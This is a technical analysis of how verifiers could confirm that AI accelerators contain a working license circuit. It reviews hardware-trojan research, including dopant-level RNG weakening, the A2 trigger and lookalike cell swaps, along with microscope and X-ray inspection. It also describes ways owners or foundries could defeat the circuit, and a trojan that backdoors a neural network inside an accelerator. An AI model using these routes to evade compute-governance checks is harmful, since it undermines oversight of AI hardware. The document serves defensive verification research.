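| Replacement for the golden chip | Methods | Result if no chip has the license circuit |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted design | Liu and colleagues, He and colleagues, *LASCA* | All chips fail, provided that the design contains the circuit and its absence is measurable |
| Other chips in the batch | Searches for outliers, including Thummala and colleagues if nobody authenticates the training devices | All chips pass |
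| Regularities in one chip's signal | Tahghigh and Salmani, the mobile-platform test | All chips pass, unless the test expects a difference between licensed and unlicensed operation |

Some algebra shows why comparison within a batch fails. Suppose genuine chips have an average reading of μ, an alteration changes a chip's reading by τ, and a share f of the batch is altered. The average of the whole batch is then μ + fτ. An altered chip differs from this average by

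τ − fτ = (1 − f)τ

and a genuine chip differs from it by fτ in the other direction, leaving aside process variation and noise.

Suppose the alteration shifts a chip's measurement by τ, which is five times the standard deviation among chips of the same kind. If 1% of the batch is altered, the altered chips are 4.95 standard deviations from the batch average and easy to spot. At 50%, both kinds are 2.5 standard deviations from the average, and the inspector sees two groups without knowing which is genuine. At 90%, the genuine chips are the outliers. When the altered fraction f reaches 100%, the altered chips' distance from the average, (1 − f)τ, is zero however large τ is, so no chip stands out. A larger batch or a better instrument would not help, because the average the inspector compares each chip against already includes the full shift.

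Statistics from a single chip fail for a different reason. The methods of Tahghigh and Salmani look for irregularities caused by extra activity, but a missing license circuit produces no activity. Its absence leaves the chip's activity slightly lower than it should be at every moment and at every window length, so there is no irregularity to detect.

A trusted design avoids the problem in principle, because it specifies what the chip should contain. But a prediction of the chip's total power would be too imprecise to reveal a running signature check. If an accelerator draws 500 watts and the simulation is accurate to 1%, the error could be as large as 5 watts, a thousand times the 5 milliwatts assumed earlier for the check.

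The verifier should instead simulate only the difference between the "on" and "off" states of the signature check and compare it with the measured difference. Test structures could then improve the prediction. For example, if they show that circuits on this wafer draw 10% less power than average, the verifier should expect a difference of 4.5 milliwatts instead of 5. A batch would fail if every chip showed zero difference, even though the chips all matched one another.

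Comparing real chips with simulated ones works only if the verifier has the true design and has checked that its license circuit controls the arithmetic units. A bypass hidden in the design's source code would be in both the simulated and real chips, so their measurements would match. If the designer hands over a clean design but builds a different one, the measurements could reveal a missing signature check, but a bypass of a few hundred transistors would be far too small to detect. A match doesn't show that the license circuit is connected in either case.

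### Why "golden-chip-free" still requires trust

*Hardware Trojan Detection Leveraging a Novel Golden Layout Model Towards Practical Applications* (2019) says that methods that do without a golden chip need a golden model instead. That describes the simulation methods well, because the inspector no longer needs a genuine chip but does need the design, a reliable transistor model and trustworthy test structures.

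Other methods rely on assumptions that are easier to overlook. Batch comparison assumes that most chips in the batch are genuine. The February method assumes that the larger group of traces is normal, which is false if a trojan is active most of the time. The January and March experiments used recordings of a clean circuit as examples of a healthy pattern.

For ordinary trojan detection, relying on a trusted design instead of a golden chip can be an advantage, because a company that designed its own chip already has the design and may have no golden chips. The company still has to model the manufacturing process accurately.

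A verifier of AI accelerators can often buy or borrow the chips, but the design is among the designer's most valuable secrets. A method that replaces golden chips with the full design may therefore make the verifier's task harder. As a compromise, the designer could disclose only the license circuit and its connections to the arithmetic units. The verifier could use this to predict the power drawn by the signature check, but not to look for bypasses in the rest of the chip.

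### Finding a few altered chips

These methods are more useful when only a minority of chips is altered, for example if someone swaps a few accelerators in transit or an owner disables the license circuit on some of them one at a time. The other chips are then a good reference, so the verifier needs neither a golden chip nor the design.

Suppose a verifier screens 10,000 accelerators, 100 of them altered, with the 93.2% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate that Thummala and colleagues measured. The screening flags about 93 altered chips and 99 genuine ones, so the verifier has to examine 192 chips closely instead of 10,000. Thummala and colleagues propose using the test this way, as a quick step between functional tests and forensic work, which can take days or weeks per device. The error rates are optimistic for accelerators because they come from detecting firmware changes on a single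 small device.

The verifier can improve the comparison by using the difference in power between the "on" and "off" states instead of total power. If this difference is about 5 milliwatts in nearly all chips and 9 in a few, those few deserve a closer look, even if nobody knows the correct value. If the measurement error is 1 milliwatt, as before, a chip at 9 would be four standard deviations above the rest.

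If an owner disables the license circuit on every accelerator in a data center, comparing those chips only with one another would not reveal the change. The verifier should therefore compare chips from several owners and production lots, or keep measurements from the factory and compare each chip with its own earlier record. Comparing a chip with itself avoids differences caused by process variation, but years of heavy use also change a chip's speed and leakage, so the verifier would need to allow for wear. This method also would not detect that a feature was already missing at the factory, because the old and new measurements would still agree.

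## A random number generator weakened without added circuitry

An attacker at the foundry can change what a chip does by altering the material of a few transistors, while leaving every gate and wire in place. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) showed how this could weaken a random number generator modeled on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. They worked with layouts and simulations, not a manufactured chip.

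### Doping

Pure silicon conducts electricity poorly, so foundries dope it by adding a little of another element to chosen areas. N-type doping supplies extra electrons, and p-type doping leaves gaps that electrons can move into. Current flows easily in only one direction across a boundary between the two types, and transistors use these boundaries to keep current on its intended path.

Separate masks determine which areas get which type of dopant. If part of a transistor gets the wrong type, the transistor can stay permanently on or off. An inverter with this change might output 1 whatever its input, although its wires and the outlines of its transistors still match the layout. Becker and colleagues note that companies already use a similar technique to hide circuit designs from copiers, so the change is feasible.

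### From 128 random bits to 32

Intel's generator starts with a circuit that produces physical noise. Further circuits process the noise into 128-bit numbers. The last stage holds two 128-bit values, K and c, which it fills from the noise. It encrypts c with the standard cipher AES, using K as the key, and the result is the random number r:

r = AES_K(c)

The stage then changes K and c and regularly mixes in fresh noise. Someone who knows neither value has a 1 in 2^128 chance of guessing r.

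The trojan fixes all of K and all but n bits of c at values the attacker chose, so r depends on only n random bits. If n is 32, the generator can produce just 4.3 billion different numbers, and an attacker trying a million a second could go through them all in 72 minutes. The trojan changes only 4 of the 32 transistors in each of 224 memory cells, or 896 transistors in total. The other transistors keep switching, so the cells draw only slightly less power.

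Becker and colleagues ran the standard statistical tests from NIST, the US standards agency, on the weakened generator with n set to 32, and it passed them all. These tests look for patterns, such as too many ones, which AES removes even when its inputs differ in only a few bits. A good generator must pass them, but passing doesn't show that its numbers are unpredictable.

### Why the self-test misses the change

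Intel's generator also tests itself whenever it powers on. It replaces the noise with a fixed sequence and reduces four outputs, totaling 512 bits, to a 32-bit checksum. This part of the test passes if the checksum matches a stored value. The trojan also passes a separate health check on the noise source because it doesn't alter that source.

The 2^512 possible outputs map to only 2^32 checksums, so about 2^480 outputs share each checksum. Test engineers call it aliasing when a faulty circuit produces the right checksum. An accidental defect has only about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of aliasing, which makes the checksum an excellent test for defects.

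An attacker who knows the fixed sequence can instead search for constants that give the right checksum. When n is 32, the attacker can choose 224 constant bits, and about 2^192 of the 2^224 combinations should work. Becker and colleagues estimate that finding one takes about 2 billion simulated tries. The average is closer to 4 billion if each try has an independent 1 in 2^32 chance, but a computer can manage either number.

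Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues (2015) give a small example in *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*, using a 4-bit generator and a 4-bit checksum. They fixed one memory cell at 0 and ran eight test patterns. Five of the eight answers were wrong, but the running checksum, which was wrong after each of the first seven patterns, was correct after the eighth.

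The proposed remedy is to keep the test patterns unknown until the chip has left the factory. In one version, the chip's user or a trusted company programs a key into the finished chip, and the patterns depend on that key. In the other, a remote system sends different patterns for each test and checks the result. The foundry then can't choose constants that it knows will pass the test, and an altered generator again has only about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing. A dishonest designer could still defeat this by including a second, unaltered generator that runs only during tests.

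Another option is to read all 512 bits of the output. In a comment on Schneier's *Surreptitiously Tampering with Computer Chips* (2013), Nicholas Weaver pointed out that Intel's design didn't allow this, and that allowing it would have stopped the attack. Almost certainly, none of the 2^224 combinations of constants would reproduce the full output.

Even a full comparison would miss a second trojan that Becker and colleagues designed. They changed the doping of two gates in an encryption circuit so that the gates used nearly twice as much energy for one combination of inputs but still produced the correct outputs. An attacker who knew about the change could recover the secret key from simulated power measurements. The more common power attacks that Becker and colleagues tried worked no better than before the change.

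### Making the doping visible

Becker and colleagues argued that inspectors could not reliably see these changes under a microscope, and so could not confirm that a golden chip was genuine. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope can reveal the changes.

The inspector polishes the chip down to the contacts, the small metal plugs that connect transistors to the first layer of wires, and scans them with a beam of electrons, which knocks other electrons out of the surface. At suitable beam settings, more electrons leave than arrive, so the surface becomes positively charged. A contact connected to a large conducting region can replace the lost electrons and looks bright. A contact connected to a small region stays charged and pulls some escaping electrons back before they reach the detector, so it looks dark. The doping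 sets the size of the region, because current cannot freely cross the boundaries between n-type and p-type silicon.

Sugawara and colleagues tested this on a chip made in a 180-nanometer process, with 100 cells that differed only in their doping. The cells were hard to tell apart under an optical microscope, but the electron microscope distinguished all four combinations of doping and surrounding silicon.

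The inspector has to image one extra layer at up to four times the usual magnification, which takes up to 16 times as many images. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that an encryption circuit of 15,000 gates would need 77 images at the lower magnification, which separates only one of the four combinations from the rest. At the same rate, the license circuit's signature check, which has about 9,000 gates, would need 46 images at the lower magnification or about 740 at the higher. Imaging an H100, which has roughly as many transistors as 20 billion simple gates, would take 100 million to 1.7 billion images.

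These estimates assume that the number of gates per image stays the same as transistors shrink. It is also uncertain how well the method works on the much smaller transistors in AI accelerators. *Voltage Contrast Within Electron Microscopy* (Vickers, Freeman and Leslie, 2023) describes the same effect as a tool for debugging modern chips, but finding a fault in one place is easier than checking billions of transistors. *CRESS* (2026), a study of attacks that involve reverse engineering, still states that electron microscopes can't detect doping changes. The 2014 experiment contradicts this for at least one older process.

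Polishing destroys the chip, so the method can check only a sample and works best against a change in the masks. Imaging from the back of the chip raises separate problems, as do cells that look alike.

### A2: a trigger that stores charge

The A2 trojan does add circuitry, but very little, and its trigger doesn't depend on a particular combination of ones and zeros. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (*A2*, 2016) built it into an open-source processor and had the chip manufactured in a 65-nanometer process. Rapidly switching one wire charges the trigger's capacitor, and the trojan then gives the running program full control of the processor.

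The chosen wire signals division by zero, which ordinary programs rarely do repeatedly. A simple program that repeatedly divided by zero activated the trojan in all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. Five ordinary benchmark programs never activated it.

In separate measurements, the trigger fired after about seven switches when the switching rate was 120 million a second. At 11 million a second, it needed about 12 switches, and in two of the ten chips it did not fire at all. The trigger turned off within about a microsecond after the switching stopped.

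The trigger is about as large as one ordinary memory cell, whereas a digital version would need 91 cells. It uses at most half a microwatt in a chip that draws 6 to 24 milliwatts, and it delays the wire's signal by 1.2 picoseconds in a clock cycle of about 4,000 picoseconds. Yang and colleagues conclude that power measurements are unlikely to detect it. They also doubt that microscopes would, because the added gate looks much like its neighbors, but they suggest searching near the memory cells that matter most for security.

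This would suit a verifier of the license circuit, who knows where the counter and enable line should be and can compare that small area with the layout. Logic tests are less promising because an owner who can run any program on an accelerator has many wires to choose from, and the verifier doesn't know which one a trigger might use. In one benchmark program on Yang's processor, about 3% of the wires hardly switched.

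A doping change adds nothing to the wiring, but it is hard to combine with a sophisticated trigger, so its effects are usually present during tests. A2 stays hidden during tests, but it adds a cell and wires that are not in the layout. Detection studies sometimes exclude both. For example, *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022), which looks for trojans in images of a chip's magnetic field, leaves analog and doping trojans out of its scope.

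A designer can also make A2 harder to insert by surrounding the most important wires with guard wires, so that a foundry can't attach anything to those wires without disturbing the guards. An inspector can check a guard wire by sending an electrical pulse down it and measuring the reflections. *T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) proposes this method and reports that it defeats A2 with an overhead of about 1%. The license circuit has few wires that need guarding, but the method relies on an honest designer.

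### Reused licenses

The random number source is the only part of the license circuit whose correct output the verifier cannot predict. If a doping change held the enable line at 1, the chip would run fast without a license and fail the first timed test, but a chip with a weakened random source would pass all six of those tests. Its license circuit would be present and connected, and would accept only genuine signatures, but the owner could reuse old licenses.

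In the earlier example, an owner of 10,000 chips saved 7.3 million licenses in a year, enough to cover nearly every number that a 20-bit source can produce. The same licenses would cover only 0.17% of the numbers from a 32-bit source. But the chip produces a new number each time it powers on, so the owner could keep restarting it until it produced a number with a saved license. This would take about 590 restarts on average, or about ten hours at one restart a minute.

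The verifier can detect this by collecting numbers and looking for repeats. If a source has n random bits, the chance of at least one repeat among m numbers is about

1 − e^(−m² / 2^(n+1))

A sound 128-bit source would practically never repeat a number. The table shows how many numbers the verifier needs for a 99% chance of seeing a repeat from a weakened one, which meets the earlier target of passing no more than 1% of defeated chips.

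| Random bits | Restarts per reused license | Numbers the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 3,100 |
| 32 | 590 | 200,000 |
| 40 | 150,000 | 3.2 million |
| 64 | 2.5 trillion | 13 billion |

A source weak enough for the owner to exploit in this way is therefore fairly easy to expose. If the change is in the masks and the constants are the same in every chip, the verifier can combine numbers from many chips. Restarting each of 10,000 chips 20 times would supply the 200,000 numbers needed for the 32-bit case. The verifier has to collect them directly from the chips, because an owner who already has a license for a number has no reason to send it to the authorizer again.

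Better license design would also help. If each license were tied to one chip, the owner could reuse only the 730 licenses saved for that chip, and would need about 5.9 million restarts, or 11 years at one restart a minute. Petrie's serial-number version needs no random numbers.

Secret keys are more exposed. If a chip used a 32-bit source to create the key that signs its location reports, an owner who knew the constants could try every possible key until one matched the chip's public key. The owner could then use that key to answer location checks from a machine elsewhere. Comparing public keys across chips would probably not reveal the problem, because among 10,000 chips with one key each, there is only about a 1% chance that any two keys match. The verifier would have to test the generator itself.

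### Access to the raw output

Some weakened sources never repeat a number in practice. For example, a source could encrypt a counter with a hidden key. Its numbers would pass the statistical tests, but anyone with the key could predict them. An owner with the key could request licenses for future numbers and stockpile those licenses before the authorizer stopped issuing them.

Metzger (2013), in a mailing-list post also titled *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, argued that chip companies should provide access to the raw output of their random number generators. The raw output alone would not expose the trojan in Becker's study, because the raw noise is still good. The verifier needs both the raw noise and the final numbers from the same run. The processing in between follows fixed rules, so the verifier can repeat it in software, and a single mismatch with the chip's final numbers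 would reveal a change.

Intel left out the usual test connections because they could undermine the generator's security. An owner who could write to the license circuit's random source could make it repeat an old number, and one who could read K and c could predict the next numbers. But the numbers themselves don't have to be secret, since the owner sends them to the authorizer anyway. A read-only connection would therefore add little risk if the generator replaced K and c after each test, though the verifier would have to confirm that nobody could write through it.

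This remedy works against a foundry that alters only the processing. A dishonest designer could replace the noise source with a circuit that encrypts a counter, and its "raw" output would look random and agree with the final numbers. The verifier would have to examine the noise source itself to rule that out.

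## Comparing microscope images of four chips with their layouts

Most hardware trojans need gates that are not in the layout, and an electron microscope can show those gates even if they never switch. An inspector who images every gate doesn't have to guess a trigger or measure a few microwatts of power. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this approach in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) on four chips with about 3.4 million cells in total. The chips were made with 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometer processes (smaller numbers mean smaller transistors).

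### Altering the layouts instead of the chips

Thorben Moos had designed the four chips during doctoral research and had them manufactured, so the team had both the chips and their layouts. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains that Moos altered the layouts because nobody can build a trojan into a finished chip. If a chip contains a NAND gate where the altered layout shows a NOR gate, an inspector sees the same mismatch as if the foundry had swapped the gates.

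A "red team" made ten changes to each chip's layout, and a "blue team" had to find them without knowing what or where they were. In six of the changes, the red team replaced a working cell with a different one of the same size. Every layout also contains filler cells, which have no logic and close the gaps between working cells, and a foundry could replace them with a trojan's gates. The red team imitated this in the other four changes by relabeling working cells as filler, so that the chip seemed to have logic where the layout had none. One slide in the team's talk reverses the six and the four, but the record of the public dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* (2022), confirms the numbers given here. The 40 changes affected about 0.001% of the cells.

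Puschner and colleagues made the usual assumption that the original layout was trustworthy and that the risk came from manufacture and transport. For a verifier who distrusts the designer, a match between the images and the layout shows only that the foundry followed the layout.

### From the back of the chip to a list of suspects

A chip's transistors lie at the bottom, under many layers of wires. To avoid removing the wires layer by layer, the team turned each chip over, milled away silicon from the back and etched away more with choline hydroxide. In the resulting images, the contacts between transistors and wires appear as bright dots. Each type of cell has its own pattern of dots.

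The microscope took several thousand overlapping images, and software stitched them together. To find each cell, the team then had to line up this picture with the layout:

1. Mirror and rotate the layout, since the images show the chip from behind.
2. Match the corners of the layout to the corners of the picture. Small stitching errors had made the picture slightly trapezoidal, so shifting and scaling were not enough.
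3. Correct the remaining offsets. The instructions for the team's software, emsec's *ChipSuite*, suggest noting the offset by hand in every fifth image and letting the program fill in the rest.
4. Cut out the picture of each cell and attach the label from the layout.

The software checked filler cells by looking for contacts, because a real filler cell has essentially none. For working cells, it used one cell of each type as a template and flagged any others of that type that looked too different from it.

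This method needs no golden chip, because cells on the same chip serve as references for one another. But it has the same weakness as comparing chips within a batch. If a foundry replaced every cell of one type, they would still match a template made from them. The inspector could take the templates from the foundry's cell library instead, but would then have to trust the library.

The comparison also requires little information about the design. The published layouts contain only the outline of each cell and an anonymous label showing which cells are of the same type. The designer of an AI accelerator could disclose the license circuit in full and only these outlines and labels for the rest of the chip. The verifier could then check the whole chip for cells that the foundry had changed, but not for a bypass that the designer had included in the layout.

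### What the blue team found

| Process | Cells | Area | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

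The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, about one per 6,600 cells. The software ran for another two to five hours per chip. If a person needed a minute to examine each flagged cell, checking the 28 nm chip would take about six hours.

These are good results for a search that covers every cell and doesn't depend on what the trojan does, but they rest on few changes. The blue team found all 18 replaced cells on the three older chips, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 15%. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the target set earlier for defeated chips, it would have had to find about 300 changes without missing any.

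Dust or debris affected 161 cells. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum. The researchers expect better results from a clean room and a microscope designed for imaging chips. A verifier has to count a hidden cell as unconfirmed. If the concern is a change in the masks, the verifier can check the same cell on a second chip made with the same masks, because dust rarely hides the same cell on both. If dust hid 161 of 3.4 million cells at random on each of two sets of chips, the expected number of cells hidden on both would be less than 0.01.

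Confirming that the license circuit is present is much easier than finding one swapped gate. If the foundry had replaced the circuit with filler cells, the signature check alone would produce thousands of mismatches. The inspection could miss half of them and the circuit's absence would still be clear. The same images would also reveal a crude decoy made of useless gates, because its cells would not match the specified circuit's.

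A more carefully made decoy could contain all the right cells and differ only in its wiring. The blue team imaged the cells but not the wires above them, so it would have missed a cut in the enable line. To trace connections, an inspector has to remove and image the layers of wiring one by one. In *SoK*, a review of 187 publications on hardware reverse engineering, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) note that a perfect result requires several samples of the same chip, because a mistake in removing a layer can be irreversible.

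### Different cells that look the same

The misses at 28 nm might have come from noisy images, which a better microscope would fix, or from the cells themselves. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) reanalyzed the published images to find out which.

To reduce noise, the researchers first lined up 50 randomly chosen copies of each type of cell and kept a contact only if it appeared in most of them. At 28 nm, even finding the contacts was hard. The software gradually lowered a brightness threshold and kept the spots that stayed separate from their neighbours over the widest range of thresholds.

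They then compared every two types of cell that have the same width but different functions:

similarity = contacts with a partner in the same position / all contacts in the two cells

The paper illustrates the formula with two OR gates. They have 16 contacts in total, and 12 have a matching contact in the other gate, so the similarity is 12/16, or 0.75. A value of 1 means the two patterns are identical.

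The average similarity was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older processes and 0.5 for the 28 nm process. Because the averaging had removed most of the noise, Dorschel and colleagues concluded that the cells themselves had become more alike. They found these identical pairs:

| Process | Pairs with identical contacts | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 1 | XOR and XNOR |
| 65 nm | None (closest pair: 0.97) | XOR and XNOR |
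| 40 nm | 1 | Tie-high and tie-low |
| 28 nm | 5 | Four pairs of inverter and buffer, one of XOR and XNOR |

The two cells in each of these pairs produce opposite outputs. A buffer strengthens a signal without changing its value, while an inverter flips it. An XNOR gate outputs 1 whenever an XOR gate would output 0. A tie-high cell holds an input at 1, and a tie-low cell holds it at 0.

The five pairs at 28 nm involve nine types of cell, since one buffer belongs to two pairs. The chip contains about 9,600 cells of these types, or 0.7% of the total. An attacker could swap any of them for its counterpart without changing the pattern of contacts. Dorschel and colleagues expect processes below 28 nm to have more such pairs. This is plausible because smaller cells have more regular patterns, but the evidence comes from four cell libraries, only one of them at 28 nm.

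### No misses on the original challenge

Dorschel and colleagues also used their method to look for the replaced cells in the original challenge. The 2023 software flagged a cell if it did not resemble its own type closely enough, while the new software flags a cell only if another type fits better. Noise tends to make a cell look less like every type, so it should cause fewer false alarms with the new software.

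| Process | Misses in 2023 | Misses in 2026 | False alarms in 2023 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 343 | 91 |

The new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed. But it raised more than 5,000 false alarms at 65 nm because the software mistook bright flaws in the images for contacts. The older method works better on these images, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both. The new method needs little computing power. Finding the contacts on the 28 nm chip took 20 hours on a laptop, and checking the averaged patterns by hand took another two to four.

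A skilled attacker might still evade the method despite its perfect score, because the red team chose its replacements at random, and most randomly chosen cells look quite different from the ones they replace. Dorschel and colleagues therefore also tested swaps within the ten most similar pairs of cells in each process. The miss rates were very high for the five identical pairs at 28 nm. At 65 nm, the software missed about 20% or less of the swaps for eight of the ten pairs, but around half for the other two.

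To show what an attacker could do with lookalikes, Dorschel and colleagues altered the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, made the check on a program's privileges always pass. Any program could then read secrets meant only for the operating system. The attack needed no new wires because the swapped cells had identical contacts and lowest wiring. They did not manufacture the altered processor, but they simulated it and could judge its appearance from existing images of the same cells.

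### A lookalike on the enable line

Suppose the license circuit's enable line passes through a buffer, and the foundry replaces that buffer with an inverter that looks identical. The arithmetic units now run at full speed without a license and slow down when one arrives. The images still match the layout, but the chip fails the first timed test.

A foundry could use a tie cell in a similar attack. Engineers may want to run prototypes without licenses during testing, so they could put an OR gate on the enable line, with one input from the signature check and the other from an override signal. In the final layout, a tie-low cell holds the override at 0. If the foundry substitutes a tie-high cell, the OR gate always outputs 1 and the chip never slows down. The first timed test would also reveal this change.

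Lookalike swaps are therefore hard to see, but they are often easy to test for because they reverse a signal all the time. The change to the Ibex processor would also become apparent as soon as an ordinary program tried something forbidden and succeeded. Dorschel and colleagues note that a trojan with a hidden trigger would need many more swaps and a more sophisticated design.

The danger is greatest where the verifier's tests do not cover the chip's behavior. Suppose a tie-low cell keeps scan access closed. If a tie-high cell replaces it, scan access stays open and the owner can write a huge allowance into the counter, yet the license circuit still passes all six timed tests and the images match the layout. The verifier should therefore identify every constant that protects the license circuit and directly test whether each one prevents what it is supposed to prevent.

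### Barring lookalikes from the design

The designer can remove the problem by telling the design software not to use any cell that has a lookalike. The software has to exclude both cells in a pair, because if the chip contained inverters but no buffers, the foundry could still replace an inverter with a buffer. If the layout contains neither, the foundry can still insert one, but it will look different from the cell it replaces.

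In the 28 nm version of Ibex, Dorschel and colleagues barred all nine types of cell, each with eight variants. The processor grew by 0.013%, its timing worsened by 0.047% and its power use rose by 0.022%. They measured these effects only at 28 nm but expect them to be smaller for the other three processes, which have fewer lookalikes. A designer has to analyze each cell library only once, and can work from the foundry's drawings if they are available.

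For a new accelerator with a governance feature, a rule with so little overhead seems well worth adopting. It doesn't help with existing chips, where the verifier has to treat every cell with a lookalike as unconfirmed until another test covers it. It also works only against attackers who use cells from the foundry's library. A foundry could instead draw a new cell with the same contacts as the original, or change the doping. Microscope settings that reveal doping might distinguish some lookalikes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect this to be extremely costly for a whole die.

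### From one square millimeter to a whole accelerator

The area of the 28 nm chip that the team examined measured 0.96 mm² and took 36 hours to image. A large AI accelerator has a die of about 800 mm². At the same rate, imaging one layer would take

800 / 0.962 × 36 hours ≈ 30,000 hours,

or about 3.4 years on one microscope. Twenty microscopes could do it in about two months. But an accelerator's transistors are much smaller than those on a 28 nm chip, so the images would need finer detail. If each pixel had to be half as wide, the microscope would need four times as many, and the time on one machine would rise to almost 14 years. The wiring adds many more layers.

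The 2026 method also produced about 95 false alarms per square millimeter on the 28 nm chip. At that rate, an 800 mm² chip would produce 76,000, and checking them at a minute each would take about eight months of full-time work. The true number would probably be higher, because an accelerator packs far more cells into each square millimeter.

If the license circuit's 40,000 transistors are packed as densely as the rest of an H100, the circuit occupies about 0.0004 mm², a square 20 micrometers on a side. Imaging that area at the 28 nm rate would take less than a minute, so almost all the work would be preparing the chip and finding the circuit. A verifier could also image a 1 mm² block around the circuit, which would take a little over 37 hours and include about 100 million transistors.

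Imaging this block is probably the best use of the microscope on an accelerator. The images would show whether the license circuit is present, whether its cells match the specification and whether someone has added gates close to the counter or the start of the enable line. They would not show the other 799 mm², where a bypass could connect directly to the arithmetic units. On each sampled chip, a verifier might also image one of the identical processing cores in full, but would miss a bypass in a different core.

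There is also little public evidence that the method works on the newest chips. Of the 40 publications on chip reverse engineering that Karadağ and colleagues could sort by manufacturing process, only four dealt with 22 nm or smaller. They conclude that current chips cannot be properly verified. Their review covers published research, so government and commercial laboratories may be further ahead. But a verifier who relied on such a laboratory would largely have to trust its results.

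### X-ray images of intact chips

X-rays pass through a chip, so in principle they can show its transistors and wires in three dimensions without removing any layers. An inspector could follow the enable line from the signature check to the arithmetic units and then return the chip to its owner.

Researchers at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute use ptychography to image these structures, which are too small for ordinary X-ray lenses to resolve. They move the sample through an X-ray beam in tiny steps, so that neighboring spots overlap, and record the pattern of scattered X-rays at each spot. A computer then works out the structure that would produce all these patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

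Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes how the team improved the resolution from 15 nanometers in 2017 to 4 nanometers in 2024. A slight wobble in the beam had blurred long exposures, so the team took many short exposures at each spot, used software to group those taken with the beam in the same position, and added up each group.

The record image shows part of a commercial chip, but the researchers had to destroy the chip to cut out a sample less than 5 micrometers across. Covering 1 mm² would take at least 40,000 such samples. A related method, laminography, can image a region of a flat chip without cutting it out. The team demonstrated it on a 16 nm chip with a resolution of 18.9 nm. The X-rays passed through a small region of the chip at a slant while the chip rotated, according to USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024).

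The team's best reported resolution was still four nanometers in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025). They write that such methods are too slow for inspecting chips on a large scale, and propose using the regular structure of chips to speed up the scans. They also want to reduce the X-ray dose, which can damage the sample. A verifier who planned to return a chip would need to know how much radiation it could tolerate.

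These experiments depend on a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution* notes that every region with a major chip industry has one but using it is expensive. Inspectors from rival countries would also have to agree on whose synchrotron to use and how to guard the chips there.

Laboratory equipment is easier to obtain but much less precise. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine at the US standards agency NIST built around an electron microscope. The electron beam hits a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip, and the platinum gives off X-rays that pass through the circuit to a detector. The team imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometers of a 130 nm chip in just over 10 hours, at a resolution of 75 to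 80 nanometers. Their previous detector needed about 240 hours for the same region, and they estimate two hours would have been enough with the new one.

The imaged layers were 3.3 micrometers thick, so the scan covered about 360 square micrometers, nearly the area of the license circuit. Scanning 1 mm² would take more than three years at 10 hours per scan, or almost eight months at two hours. The resolution was high enough to show the old chip's 160-nanometer wires, but an accelerator's fine wires and transistors would be blurred. The method also still damages the chip, because the team had to thin it until only six layers of circuitry and a little silicon remained. Fonseca and colleagues write that the chip industry has no great option for fast, non-destructive imaging at resolutions finer than 500 nanometers in its own laboratories.

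## A trojan in a machine-learning accelerator

Most of the trojans so far were in encryption circuits or small processors. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2024) put one into a commercial accelerator for neural networks, Xilinx's Deep Learning Processing Unit (DPU). They ran the altered DPU on an FPGA board, not a custom-made chip, and used it for a network that recognizes traffic signs.

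### Changing a model inside the chip

A neural network's behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Someone who changes the right ones can plant a backdoor, so that the network works normally until a chosen pattern appears in its input. Users can usually protect themselves by checking the stored parameters against a good copy. This trojan evades that check because it replaces parameters only once they are inside the accelerator, leaving the stored model unchanged.

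The attacker needs access twice. During design or manufacture, someone adds a small circuit to the part of the DPU that loads parameters from memory. The target model usually doesn't exist yet, so the circuit stays inactive. After the chip is in use, the attacker obtains the model, works out which parameters to change and programs the new values into the circuit. The circuit then replaces those parameters whenever that model runs and leaves other models unchanged.

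The circuit can store only a few values, so Warnecke and colleagues looked for the fewest parameter changes that would create the backdoor. For a pattern covering 6.25% of the image, an existing method needed 60 changes and theirs needed seven. The DPU's 8-bit arithmetic made the backdoor less reliable, so they changed 30 parameters. The network then classified 78% of stop signs bearing the pattern as right-of-way signs. Its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 94%.

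The trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and added no clock cycles to its running time. A custom chip would probably need a slightly larger trojan, because it would need an extra programming interface to load the new values. Warnecke and colleagues loaded them by reconfiguring the FPGA and did not build this interface.

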